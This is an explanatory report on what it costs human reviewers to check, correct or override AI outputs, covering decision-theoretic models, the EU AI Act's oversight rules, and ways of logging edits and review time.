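# Measuring what it costs people to disagree with an AI system

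## What disagreeing with an AI involves and why it costs something

The cost of disagreeing with an AI system is everything a person gives up by not accepting one of its outputs, which can include time, effort, money or standing. The person may be a radiologist reading a scan that software has already marked, or a writer looking at a suggested sentence. Survey methodologists, behavioural economists and researchers in human-computer interaction have each studied parts of this cost, largely because it may explain why people who review AI output often let its mistakes through.

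*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), a randomized experiment on how people review AI suggestions, includes a screen where disagreeing with the AI takes a little more work than agreeing. The reviewer sees a table of greenhouse gas emissions from a company's report and a statement that, according to the AI, the 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533. (Scope 3 covers indirect emissions along a company's value chain, such as business travel.) The reviewer can accept the figure with one click on "Correct", but answering "Incorrect" also requires typing the right value into an empty box.

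Suppose the AI had read the neighbouring column and offered 869, the figure for 2019. The reviewer can accept it with a click. Disputing it means finding the right row and column, checking the unit, perhaps rereading the rules at the foot of the screen on what counts as a valid figure, and then clicking and typing. Nobody has forbidden or discouraged the answer "incorrect", but it takes more work.

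### The acts of disagreement and the parts of the cost

A person who does not accept an output can *challenge*, *edit* or *reject* it. To challenge an output is to dispute it and ask for a justification or a new attempt, which leaves the matter open for the moment. To edit it is to change part of it and keep the rest. To reject it is to discard it, whether or not something else takes its place. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), a study of 250,000 conversations, uses similar labels for what users do with an answer, including "adapt", "critique" and "reject". It has a separate label for users who only ask for an explanation, which is sensible because someone who asks how the AI reached an answer is often still finding out whether there is anything to dispute.

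An *override* is an outcome in which the final decision differs from the AI's recommendation. A user can challenge a recommendation without overriding it. The user may press a chatbot for its reasons, find them good and accept the recommendation, but the challenge still takes effort.

Disagreeing with an AI has three kinds of cost. *Checking cost* is the cost of finding out whether the output is wrong, before any disagreement. *Correction cost* is the cost of rejecting or repairing an output the person already believes is wrong. *Accountability cost* is the blame, legal exposure, need to justify the decision, or damage to reputation that comes after going against the AI.

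The accountability cost is close to nothing on the emissions screen, because no manager will ask a crowdworker to defend a typed number. In an office, it may be the largest part of the cost of disagreeing. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), from the Dutch data protection authority (AP), gives the example of an assessor who leaves a job interview convinced that the candidate lacks leadership qualities, while an algorithm has scored the same candidate a 9 based on the cover letter. The assessor may be right, but an impression from an interview is harder to explain to other people than a number.

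This part of the cost, the effect on a person's standing, can also be negative. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) models a worker whose evaluator can see, and penalises, reliance on AI. In the model, the worker gains standing by disagreeing with the AI, and so may disagree too often, ignoring some recommendations that would have improved accuracy.

Unlike the other parts of disagreeing, checking takes effort before the reviewer knows whether there is anything to dispute, so reviewers spend that effort on right outputs as well as wrong ones. In the emissions task, people spent an average of 54 seconds on a screen with a wrong figure and 55 seconds on a screen with a right one. At that pace, a reviewer works for about eighteen minutes for each error there is to find if the AI errs once in twenty screens, and about an hour and a half if it errs once in a hundred. Each remaining error therefore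 takes longer to find as the AI becomes more accurate, even though the individual checks are no harder.

The effort of correcting an error also affects whether people check for one. A reviewer who knows that finding a fault means having to fill an empty box with a replacement has less reason to look for faults. Checking and correcting also overlap, at least on a task like this, where finding the right cell in the table both exposes the error and supplies the replacement. On other tasks, correcting can take much longer than checking. A lawyer may see in a minute that a case summary must be wrong and still need the afternoon to write a correct one.

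Designers call steps like the empty box *friction*, meaning a step or delay added to an action, whether on purpose or by accident. The box is there because whoever commissioned the work wants the right value, which "incorrect" alone does not provide, but it adds friction only to answering "incorrect".

### Two ways for a review to go wrong

An AI output is right or wrong, and the reviewer either leaves it or changes it. That makes four cases.

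| | The AI output is right | The AI output is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer accepts it | Right output kept | Undercorrection: the error survives |
| The reviewer changes or rejects it | Overcorrection: a right output spoiled | Error caught |

*Undercorrection* means leaving a wrong output in place, and its rate is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers accept. *Overcorrection* means changing or rejecting a right output, and its rate is the share of right outputs that reviewers change. The rates have different denominators, so neither can replace the other. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) call these failures overreliance and underreliance in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. A *surviving error* is a wrong output that remains after human review.

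The table is a little coarser than it looks, because Beck and colleagues count an error as caught once the reviewer marks the figure as incorrect, even if the reviewer then types another wrong number. They knew which column each output belonged in because they had written the wrong figures themselves. In ordinary work nobody knows this in advance, so an organisation that wants to test its reviewers may have to use *seeded errors*, which are known mistakes placed among real outputs.

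Disagreement should not be effortless, because people may then change outputs that were right, which are the cases in the left-hand column. Suppose 20 of 100 outputs are wrong, and reviewers properly repair every error they catch. If they accept 8 of the wrong outputs and spoil 4 of the right ones, they finish with 12 errors. If disagreement becomes so easy that they accept only 4 wrong outputs but also spoil 12 right ones, on impulse or after reading them carelessly, they finish with 16 errors, even though undercorrection has halved.

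These numbers are invented, but the trade-off is real. When Beck and colleagues required reviewers to type the right value, the reviewers left more wrong figures uncorrected but changed fewer right ones to wrong ones. Requiring a little more effort to disagree can prevent mistaken corrections, because someone who has to supply a better answer may notice that there isn't one. How much effort to require depends on how often the AI errs and how each kind of mistake affects people. Since most outputs of a good system are right, wrongly changing a small share of them can do more damage than missing a large share of the errors.

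### Why a small cost changes what people do

A few seconds of typing seems too little to matter. Two old findings about human behaviour suggest otherwise.

To save mental effort, people tend to stop at an answer that is good enough, a habit psychologists call satisficing. Survey researchers see a form of it when respondents notice that a certain answer brings follow-up questions and start to avoid that answer. Beck and colleagues took their hypothesis about the empty box from this literature. Vasconcelos and colleagues draw on the economic version of the idea, in which people weigh the effort of a way of deciding against its likely benefit, often without being aware of it. On their account, overreliance is a choice, and they point out that people rarely send an automatically suggested reply to an important email to their boss. The tool is the same as for any other email, but people have more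 to gain from getting the answer right.

People also stay with defaults. A *default* is the outcome that takes effect if the person does nothing further. Most employees whose firm enrols them automatically in a pension plan stay in it, including many who would never have filled in the form to join. Some AI outputs are defaults in this strict sense, such as a benefit decision that goes out on Friday unless a caseworker stops it. The emissions figure is not a default, because the reviewer has to click something either way. But a recommendation can still influence people the way a default does, because it is already on the screen and complete, while the person has to produce any alternative themselves.

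Interviews with people who wrote with an AI are consistent with this. *Reactive Writers* (2026) reports that participants readily accepted suggestions they only tangentially agreed with, partly because judging a sentence was easier than writing one. Many treated the suggestion as a template to change later, which made them more willing to accept it. The paper offers the default effect only as a possible explanation, and participants also liked how polished the suggestions were, so saving effort was not their only reason for accepting them.

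*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) provides more exact evidence by measuring separately how well people tell cases apart and how readily they say yes. It compared a design in which the AI makes a recommendation with one in which it does not. The recommendation made people readier to say yes but no better at telling cases apart. Overall performance stayed the same, so an evaluation that measured only performance would have missed the change. The paper attributes the shift to people saving effort, which is plausible, but the shift alone does not show its cause.

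### Believing the AI and not bothering to dispute it

Two reviewers who click "correct" under the same wrong figure from an AI leave identical records, but they may have different reasons. One may believe the AI, while the other has doubts, or has formed no opinion, and does not think the matter is worth the trouble.

The second reviewer need not be lazy or misinformed, as *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) shows. The paper models a rational person who knows how likely the AI's answer and their own would be to be right, and who has to put in effort to produce their own. This person will accept the AI's answer even in some cases where their own would more probably be right, because the "effort to override is not worth the marginal gain". (The paper calls this overreliance too, which is a wider use of the word than the share of wrong outputs accepted.) The model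 shows that effort alone can be enough to make an idealised person accept too much, but not how often it is the reason real people do.

*OmniScribble* (2026) provides some direct observation on a small scale. It describes a tool that proposes movements for animated sketches, which users can accept, repair by hand or have the AI generate again. Its eight participants accepted most proposals immediately. They often accepted ones they could see were imperfect, because the result was practical enough and refining it was not worth more waiting. Sometimes they expected a later stage of the software to smooth out the flaw. Five participants stepped in at least once. We cannot infer much about a hospital from eight people making sketches, where a slightly crooked path is a minor mistake. But misplaced trust does not explain why participants accepted flaws they had seen.

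The distinction matters because the remedies differ. If reviewers accept errors because they believe the AI, telling them how often and in what kinds of cases it is wrong should help. If they accept errors because disputing them is too much trouble, they may already know this, and telling them will change little until checking or correcting takes less effort or the errors matter more to them.

It also suggests how to tell the two apart. Researchers can change how hard it is to disagree, without changing what the reviewer knows about the AI, and see which acceptances disappear. They can also measure the cost of disagreeing in money. *Willingness to pay* is the most money a person would give up to obtain or avoid something, as revealed by a choice with real stakes. If a reviewer will give up 10 pence of earnings to skip a correction, but not 20, then skipping it is worth between 10 and 20 pence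 to them.

In practice, however, it is harder to separate people who accept an AI's answers to save trouble from those who accept them because they believe them. Someone who accepts answers to save trouble seldom checks them, so they seldom find errors and can come to believe the AI is reliable.

### The right to override and its price

This matters because a common way to keep AI systems safe is to put a person in charge of them. *Article 14* of the EU AI Act takes this approach for systems the Act classes as high-risk. The people who oversee such a system must be able to decide not to use it, or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

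These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the dates. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the high-risk rules take effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

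In the terms set out above, awareness of automation bias addresses misplaced belief, and the power to override makes disagreement possible. Neither limits how much disagreement may cost. Article 14 does require that people can oversee the system "effectively", with appropriate interface tools. A strict reader might take "effectively" to imply a limit on that cost, but the text does not state one.

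Staff can have the authority to override an automated system for years while their working conditions make it very hard to use. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, describes such a case in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). From 2014 to 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. Client advisors could change the category, but they had excessive workloads and little guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used automated income matching to send debt notices to welfare recipients, staff could also override the system in theory, but their targets rewarded the number of notices, so time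 spent checking made the targets harder to meet.

The EDPS's later *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, comes closer to regulating the cost of disagreeing. It asks whether operators have realistic time for review, whether the override button is easy to reach, and whether they can halt the whole system without risk of reprisal. These questions address checking, correction and accountability respectively. The checklist also calls for organisations to record and analyse every override, while for decisions in general it proposes auditing a sample, with 10% as its example. Analysing overrides is valuable, but it also adds to the accountability cost, because operators can be sure an override will be reviewed and can expect to avoid review if they accept the system's output.

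## When disputing an error is worth the trouble

Giving reviewers more time, a handier override button or protection from reprisals will help them catch more errors only if it changes what they do. Predicting their response requires a rule for how they decide, given the costs of disagreeing and their beliefs about the AI. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) derived a simple rule of this kind, and Holstein and colleagues built their model of the rational reviewer on it.

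### Accepting the answer or working it out

In both versions, a person sees the AI's answer and either accepts it or solves the task alone. Holstein and colleagues describe this choice with five quantities. P_AI is the probability that the AI's answer is right, and P_H is the probability that the person's own answer would be right. A right final answer earns a reward γ (gamma), and a wrong one brings a penalty β (beta). Solving the task takes effort λ (lambda), measured in the same units as the reward, whether or not the person gets it right.

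The person compares what each option brings on average:

Accept: P_AI × γ − (1 − P_AI) × β

Solve: P_H × γ − (1 − P_H) × β − λ

Accepting is at least as good as solving when

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β)

The sum γ + β is what the person has at stake, the gap between being right and being wrong. Effort divided by this stake is how far, in percentage points, the AI's accuracy can fall below the person's before the person stops accepting its answers.

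Suppose a right answer earns 6 pence, as it did for the baseline group in Holstein and colleagues' experiment, a wrong answer costs nothing, and the reviewer values the effort of solving at 1 penny. Then λ/(γ + β) is 1/6, so a rational reviewer accepts answers from an AI up to about 17 percentage points less accurate than themselves. A reviewer who would be right 80% of the time earns an average of 4.8 pence by solving, or 3.8 after subtracting the penny of effort. Accepting the answer of an AI that is right 65% of the time earns an average of 3.9 pence. Accepting therefore leaves the reviewer 0.1 pence better off per question, but whoever needs the answers gets 15 fewer right ones per hundred.

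Higher stakes shrink the difference needed to justify the effort. If a right answer earned 60 pence, a difference of less than 2 points would be enough to justify the same penny of effort. But even a person who never makes mistakes will accept some of the AI's. In an example from Bansal and colleagues, solving the problem yourself takes effort worth half the reward for a right answer, and the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward. A perfectly accurate person then accepts any AI answer that has at least a 75% chance of being right.

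The rule needs strong assumptions. The person has to know their own accuracy, which Bansal and colleagues assume is the same for every case. The AI has to report a confidence that matches how often it is right, and the person has to believe that confidence.

There is also no option to check the AI's answer for errors, so the effort λ combines checking and correcting. This does little harm when checking an answer takes nearly as much work as producing one. *The Checking Problem* (2026), on the use of AI in regulated firms, describes this as typical of work that depends on judgement. But checking fields extracted from documents takes much less work than extracting them, so for tasks like that we need to separate the effort of checking from the effort of correcting.

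### Checking first and correcting afterwards

Let p be the share of outputs that are wrong, and d the chance that checking a wrong output exposes the error. L is what the reviewer personally loses if an error stands, c is the cost of correcting the error, and v is the cost of checking the output.

A reviewer who accepts everything loses p × L per output on average. A reviewer who checks pays v every time. With probability p × d they find an error and pay c to correct it, and with probability p × (1 − d) they miss one and lose L. Comparing the two totals gives the rule. Checking pays only if

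p × d × (L − c) > v

A check helps only when it exposes an error. Correcting that error then spares the reviewer a loss of L but imposes a burden of c. If c is larger than L, the reviewer will not correct even an error they have already found, so they have no reason to look for one.

Suppose a reviewer has 1,000 records, 5% of which are wrong. Checking a record takes 50 cents' worth of effort, and checks expose 80% of errors. Each uncorrected error costs the reviewer $14. If a correction costs $1, it saves $13, so a check gains an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × $13, or $0.52, just more than the 50 cents it costs. The reviewer therefore checks every record, corrects 40 of the 50 errors and misses 10.

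Then the employer starts asking for a written justification of each correction, which raises the cost of a correction to $2.50. The gain from a check falls to 0.05 × 0.8 × $11.50, or $0.46. This is less than a check costs, so the reviewer stops checking and all 50 errors remain uncorrected.

| | Correction costs $1.00 | Correction costs $2.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain from one check | $0.52 | $0.46 |
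| Cost of one check | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Reviewer's total cost if they check every record | $680 | $740 |
| Reviewer's total cost if they check none | $700 | $700 |
| Surviving errors if the reviewer takes the cheaper option | 10 | 50 |

Checking stops being worthwhile for the reviewer once a correction costs more than $1.50. The new requirement adds no work, because a reviewer who has stopped checking finds no errors and so writes no justifications. If the reviewer had kept checking, it would have added only $60 of work across the 1,000 records. An employer who measured the burden by the hours staff spend on justifications would conclude that the requirement imposes no burden.

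The rule depends on the reviewer's own loss, which can be much smaller than the harm an error does. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes skimming AI-written code changes as a cost-benefit decision that is rational if the consequences of a missed defect feel remote to the reviewer. Suppose each surviving record error costs the employer $200. Even with the justification requirement, a check that takes 50 cents of effort is worth $7.90 on average to the employer, but only 46 cents to the reviewer who decides whether to make it.

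Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi model this split between worker and institution in *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026). They find that access to AI can make a worker less valuable to the institution even if the worker is fully rational and misjudges nothing. Small differences in how well workers detect errors can also lead to quite different ways of working, such as handing a task to the AI with or without checking the result.

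Huang and colleagues' version of the checking rule also allows for failed repairs, because a worker who finds an error and redoes the task may get it wrong again. If the reviewer's corrections in the example were right only 90% of the time, the gain from a check at the lower correction cost would fall to 0.05 × 0.8 × ($12.60 − $1.00), or about $0.46, and the reviewer would stop checking even without any new paperwork.

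Mistaken corrections further weaken the case for checking. Suppose a reviewer who checks every output wrongly changes 1% of the correct ones, and each change costs $1.00 to make and leaves an error that costs $14. Since 95% of outputs are correct, these mistakes add about 14 cents to the average cost of a check, which is several times the 2-cent margin.

The jump from 10 surviving errors to 50 depends on assuming that the reviewer either does a full check or none at all. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, lets the reviewer choose how long to look. The chance of finding an existing error rises quickly at first and then levels off, following 1 − e^(−V/κ), where V is the number of minutes spent and κ (kappa) is the average time to find an error. Starting a check is worthwhile only if the error rate p is above κ/(L − c). With an average of 5 minutes to find an error (κ), 10 minutes to repair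 it (c) and a loss of 10 hours if it stands (L), that threshold is about 0.85%.

Above the threshold, the reviewer keeps looking until the share of outputs with an undiscovered error has fallen to the same 0.85%. If correcting an error takes 130 minutes instead of 10, the share rises to 1.06%. That is about two more undiscovered errors per 1,000 outputs, because the reviewer stops checking each output slightly sooner.

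Reviewers who can stop partway should therefore check gradually more as the error rate rises, while reviewers who face a single all-or-nothing check should switch abruptly from not checking to checking. Lijo tested the model on an AI reviewer that checked financial figures and was given the costs in its instructions. Partial checks would have been worth something, but in 96% of reviews the AI looked up either nothing or every line, and it switched near the error rate at which a full check became worthwhile. The test covered only one AI model acting on stated costs, so it doesn't show which pattern people follow.

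### A penalty only for being wrong

In the rules so far, a person loses something by disagreeing whether or not they turn out to be right. But people are often blamed only when they turn out to be wrong. A judge who releases a defendant against an algorithm's advice, for example, may be blamed only if the defendant commits a crime. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models a penalty that applies only to overrides that prove wrong. Preferences are "recommendation-dependent" when a recommendation changes what a person stands to lose as well as what they believe.

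The person chooses between a safe action, such as jailing the defendant, and a risky one, such as release. Choosing the safe action when the risky one would have turned out fine costs c_I, and choosing the risky action when it turns out badly costs c_II. These costs of mistakes are unrelated to the correction cost c. If the person took the risky action against a safe recommendation, a bad outcome adds Δ_II (delta) to c_II.

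Write r for the probability of a bad outcome, as the person judges it after taking the recommendation into account. The risky action then costs r × (c_II + Δ_II) on average, and the safe one costs (1 − r) × c_I. The person takes the risk only if

r ≤ c_I/(c_I + c_II + Δ_II)

If both mistakes carry a loss of 1 and there is no extra penalty, the threshold is 1/2. Adding a penalty of 1 lowers it to 1/3. Without the penalty, a judge who puts the chance of a bad outcome at 40% releases the defendant, because the expected loss is 0.4 for release and 0.6 for jail. With the penalty, the expected loss for release rises to 0.8, so the judge chooses jail, although their estimate of the risk is the same.

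McLaughlin and Spiess give institutional reasons for such a penalty, including audits and malpractice claims, and expect it to be larger for some errors than for others. A doctor who orders an unnecessary test against an algorithm's advice may annoy an insurer, while one who skips a recommended test and misses a disease may face a lawsuit. A judge who jails someone harmless may face no penalty, because nobody sees how that person would have behaved if released.

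The penalty can also be purely psychological. People tend to feel losses more strongly than equal gains (loss aversion), and they may count as a loss any result worse than the recommended action would have brought. McLaughlin and Spiess show that someone who feels losses twice as strongly as gains acts as though Δ_II equaled c_II, which gives the same fall from 1/2 to 1/3 without any audit or lawsuit.

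### Separating a fixed cost from a contingent one

Typing a replacement value is a fixed cost because the reviewer has to do it for every correction. A penalty for overrides that prove wrong is contingent on the outcome. Accountability costs can be fixed, such as a report that staff must write after every override, or contingent, such as an inquiry held only after a bad outcome.

McLaughlin and Spiess also work out the case of a fixed cost. If any departure from a safe recommendation costs k, the person takes the risk only if r is at most (c_I − k)/(c_I + c_II), or zero if that is negative. When both mistakes cost 1, a fixed cost of 1/3 and a contingent penalty of 1 both give a threshold of 1/3, so decisions made at those stakes would fit either explanation.

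When the stakes are lower, the explanations imply different behavior. Suppose the loss from playing safe by mistake falls to 1/4 and everything else stays the same. Under the contingent penalty, the threshold drops to 1/9, so the judge still releases defendants whose risk is below about 11%. Under the fixed cost, the judge never departs from a safe recommendation, even when certain it is wrong, because the fixed cost of 1/3 exceeds the 1/4 loss from the mistake.

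Following advice that one knows to be wrong is therefore evidence of a fixed cost, because someone who is certain of being right has no reason to fear a penalty for being wrong, at least if they trust whoever will judge the outcome. McLaughlin and Spiess think that following such advice may be less realistic in settings such as courts and hospitals. It seems quite ordinary in small matters. People animating sketches with *OmniScribble*, for example, accepted flaws they could see.

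An organisation can also change one cost at a time. If it abolishes the report but still investigates bad outcomes, a rise in overrides would suggest that the fixed cost of writing the report had been deterring people. It can test the contingent cost, the risk of punishment, by keeping the report and promising not to punish honest mistakes.

### Why an acceptance rate cannot separate cost from belief

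Suppose two reviewers, Ana and Ben, each accept all 1,000 records without checking. Ana correctly believes that 5% are wrong, but each correction costs her $2.50. Ben's corrections cost $1.00 each, but he underestimates the error rate at 4.4%. Both expect to gain about 46 cents from a check that costs 50 cents, so their acceptance rates are the same.

Doval, Eilat and colleagues (2024), in *Revealed Information*, show how general the problem is. They imagine an analyst who sees how often a judge grants bail, but not which defendants would have reoffended. Without some restriction on the judge's beliefs and preferences, the analyst can explain any rate of bail by supposing that the judge starts out indifferent between the options, since any mixture of them is then rational. If the analyst knows what the judge gains and loses from each outcome, the rate does limit what the judge could have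 believed. Similarly, we can learn about a reviewer's beliefs from an acceptance rate only if we already know their costs, and about their costs only if we already know their beliefs.

More choices of the same kind may not help. Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, gives the example of a woman whose husband is paralysed and may or may not recover. She is indifferent about buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he does not recover. If money is worth the same to her either way, she must put the chance that he stays paralysed at 10%. But if money is worth twice as much to her when he recovers, because they can spend it together, her indifference implies a chance of about 18%. Even with a complete record of her choices between such bets, we could not tell which is right, because a higher probability of an outcome, combined with a proportionally lower value of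 money in it, would lead to the same choices.

A reviewer's beliefs and losses can trade off in the same way. Ana would expect to gain the same 52 cents from a check if she thought 5% of records were wrong and each caught error saved her $13, or if she thought 2.5% were wrong and each saved her $26. The amount she will pay for a check at one correction cost reveals only the product of the error rate she believes and her saving per caught error.

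Changing the correction cost by a known amount can separate how often a person expects to correct an error from how much she expects each correction to save. Suppose Ana will accept a checking cost of up to 52 cents when a correction costs $1.00, and up to 46 cents when it costs $2.50. The extra $1.50 lowers the value of a check by 6 cents, so she must expect to pay it in 4% of cases, which is her estimate of p × d. Dividing 52 cents by 4% gives a saving of $13 per caught error, and adding back the $1.00 correction cost gives a loss of $14 if an error stands. If she had believed in a 2.5% error rate and a $26 saving, the value of a check would have fallen by only 3 cents.

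This works only if Ana's beliefs stay the same while the cost changes, and if a dollar is worth the same to her whether or not the record is wrong. The second assumption seems safe for small payments, unlike in the case of the paralysed husband. Splitting the 4% into an error rate and a detection rate would require more evidence, such as her estimate of how many errors she catches.

Researchers can also ask reviewers directly how likely an output is to be wrong. *Errors in Learning from Others' Choices* (2021) points to survey methods for collecting such probabilities, but warns that neither choices alone nor beliefs alone can separate errors at the two stages of a decision. Recording both is more useful. For example, if a reviewer puts the chance of an error at 30% and still accepts the output, belief in the AI does not fully explain the choice.

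Lijo finds the same ambiguity in a well-known experiment with consultants. On a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly, consultants working without AI took about 38 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time. Those who had GPT-4 and some training in prompting took about 26 minutes and were right 60% of the time. They may have trusted the AI too much, or they may have checked less because they saw that little depended on the answer. Lijo suggests varying the stakes or telling participants the AI's error rate on the task. If telling them the error rate makes them check more, trusting the AI too much was at least part of the reason they checked less.

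### Whether people decide like this

The model may seem to be of little use, because people don't multiply five numbers together before clicking "Correct" and we can barely measure the model's inputs. Holstein and colleagues accept that people are not purely rational, and that effort and individual accuracy are hard to observe and differ between people and tasks.

Vasconcelos and colleagues claim that, across many people, a way of deciding should be used more when it becomes easier or more rewarding relative to the alternatives. Their account does not require people to calculate this consciously, and it does not have to predict each person correctly. In their maze experiments, overreliance fell when the AI's explanations were easier to check and when right answers paid more. A fixed habit of agreeing with machines would not easily explain the effect of pay.

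For most purposes, the model requires only that choices respond to costs and stakes in the direction it predicts. If a group of reviewers accepted just as many wrong outputs after checking became much easier and mistakes had much worse consequences for them, the cost of disagreeing would be a poor explanation of their behaviour.

The exact thresholds are less certain. No reviewer can tell a gain of 52 cents from a cost of 50, and reviewers differ in how much effort a check takes them. Suppose an employer spreads the 1,000 records over many reviewers, whose checking costs range evenly from 30 to 70 cents. When a correction costs $1.00, checking is worthwhile for 55% of reviewers and 28 errors go uncorrected. When it costs $2.50, checking is worthwhile for 40% of reviewers and 34 errors go uncorrected. The justification requirement then adds 6 uncorrected errors rather than 40.

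## Recording edits, rejections and the effort behind them

The rules for deciding when a check is worthwhile assume that the costs of checking and correcting are known. To estimate these costs for real reviewers, an organisation has to record what they do with each AI output and how long they take. Many systems store only whether the user accepted the output, which is of little use because many combinations of cost and belief could produce the same acceptance rate.

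### What to log

For example, a caseworker at an insurance company might review letters drafted by an AI. A draft appears on her screen at 10:00:00. Forty seconds later she starts changing the payment from $450 to $540, and at 10:01:30 she sends the letter. A full record has six parts, in the order they happen.

| What to record | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The output shown | What the reviewer had to judge | Whether she read it |
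| Time to first action | Roughly, the first stretch of checking | Breaks, and any checking after that action |
| The act chosen (accept, edit, reject, challenge) | The visible response | The reason for it |
| The content of the change | The size and kind of repair | Abandoned attempts, and thought |
| Time to finish | Checking and correcting together | Work outside the software |
| The final outcome | How the case turned out | How it would have turned out otherwise |

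The log has to keep the draft exactly as it appeared, because the final letter alone does not show which words the caseworker changed. It also has to keep the drafts she left unchanged, because the share of outputs she disputed can't be calculated without them.

The total of ninety seconds is sound, but counting the first forty as checking and the next fifty as correcting is a guess unless the log also shows what she was looking at. She may have spotted the wrong amount after five seconds and spent the next thirty-five looking up the right one. Or she may have fixed the amount as soon as she saw it and then read the rest of the letter.

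### Time, edits and thought

Many translators now *post-edit*, which means they repair a machine's translation instead of writing their own, and researchers have spent decades studying how much work this saves. They usually use the framework of the translation scholar Hans Krings, who distinguished three kinds of effort. Temporal effort is the time the job takes. Technical effort is the work of making the changes, such as deleting, inserting and moving words. Cognitive effort is the thinking needed to find a fault and decide what to do about it.

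A common measure of technical effort is HTER, the human-targeted translation edit rate. It is the smallest number of edits that would turn the draft into the final text, divided by the number of words in the final text. Inserting, deleting or replacing a word counts as one edit, and so does moving a phrase.

If an editor changes the draft "Patients should take the tablets before meals" to "Patients should not take the tablets before meals", that is one insertion in a final text of eight words, so HTER is 1/8, or 0.125. Changing the draft to "Patients must swallow these pills before meals" takes four replacements in a final text of seven words, so HTER is 4/7, or about 0.57. The stylistic edit scores more than four times as high as the edit that could keep someone out of hospital.

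Counting characters instead of words has the same defect. *MindCopilot* (2026), which evaluates writing with language models, gives the example of a temperature corrected from 273 K to 298 K. Only two characters change, but the person making the correction has to know or find out the right temperature. The paper proposes a distance that gives more weight to changes of fact, method or cause.

Another remedy is to have experts classify the edits. Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, describe schemes that separate good corrections from unnecessary changes and from changes that make the text worse. They also score errors by severity, with 1 for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one. Expert classification provides far more information than HTER, but an expert has to read every text, so it suits a sample better than a whole year's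 output.

Edit distance also compares only the draft and the final version. An editor who tries three wordings and then restores the original has an HTER of zero, the same as an editor who never opened the file. A keystroke log would show the difference. Pauses between keystrokes are a rough sign of cognitive effort, and some laboratories add eye tracking or ask people to think aloud.

A pause can also mean that someone has taken a break. In *QE4PE*, a study with 42 professional translators, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) dropped pauses of more than five minutes and found that this did not affect their results. Minder and colleagues asked their post-editors to work without interruption, and warn that the recorded times may be inaccurate if they didn't. Any cut-off is risky because the longest times may come from breaks or from the hardest repairs, which a study of the effort of disagreeing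 most needs to keep.

In *Time Is Effort*, Vadehra, Saunders and colleagues (2025) had eight professional editors correct thousands of English sentences, some in their original form and some already run through a grammar tool. They tried to predict the time spent on each sentence from its length and the number and type of edits. Predicted and actual time had a correlation of 0.565, so the predictions account for about a third of the variation. Rewording, punctuation and deciding whether a sentence needed correcting at all added the most time.

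Editors spent an average of 31 seconds on an original sentence and about 27 seconds on one that a grammar tool had already corrected. The saving was small because a better draft reduces correcting much more than checking, and editors still had to read the corrected sentence, compare it with the original and make up their minds about it.

Much of the remaining variation comes from differences between people and between texts. Sarti and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the time each passage took. It explained 93% of the variation when it included the identity of the translator and of the passage, but 41% without them. We would therefore learn very little from comparing a fast reviewer on one system with a slow reviewer on another. To avoid this problem, Sarti and colleagues gave everyone a trial task, sorted them into fast, average and slow groups, and spread each group evenly over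 the versions of the software being compared. At the end, everyone did another task on the same plain version, which gave a baseline for each person.

### The same measures with language models

Edit counts and editing time can point in different directions when translators work from a language model's draft. *Extending CREAMT* (Castaldo, Castilho and colleagues, 2025) found that professional literary translators spent significantly less time post-editing such a draft than translating from scratch. *Emotion Profiling in LLM-Based Literary Translation* (Castaldo, Monti and Castilho, 2026), which reuses those translations, adds that GPT-4's drafts received more edits but took much less time to edit. It suggests that translators may make many small adjustments to a fluent draft. Judged by edit counts alone, GPT-4 would appear to have made translators work harder.

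In *Measuring translation trainees' effort in AI-assisted post-editing*, Yao, Han and Li (2025) studied 26 postgraduate students as they post-edited machine translations from English into Chinese, half of the time with reasoning and suggestions from GPT-4. The help did not significantly change how long they took, but it significantly increased their technical effort, which measuring time alone would have missed. Its effect on cognitive effort was inconsistent across the eye-tracking and pause measures.

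Reading time can depend on whether a person or a language model wrote the text. *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (2026) compared 496 human articles with rewrites by language models. The rewrites were shorter and took slightly less time to read in total, but more time per word. These times are predictions from a model trained on eye-tracking data rather than measurements of readers, and the difference may matter little in practice. Still, an employer who uses word counts and a reading rate for human prose to estimate how long it takes to check a language model's text will probably underestimate it slightly.

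### Checking after accepting

Programming assistants log a great deal, because every suggestion, acceptance and keystroke passes through the editor, but the logs don't show what the programmer was doing in between. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2024) asked 21 programmers who had used GitHub Copilot to watch recordings of their own sessions and label each stretch with one of twelve activities. The programmers spent about 22% of the time thinking about or verifying suggestions, more than on any other activity, including writing new code.

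The programmers also often accepted a suggestion before reading it properly, partly because code is easier to read once it is in place. The time to first action is then only a second or two, and the acceptance is almost no evidence of whether the programmer agreed with the suggestion. The later checking looks like ordinary work on the file in the log. A better record would include how much of the accepted code is still there over the next few minutes.

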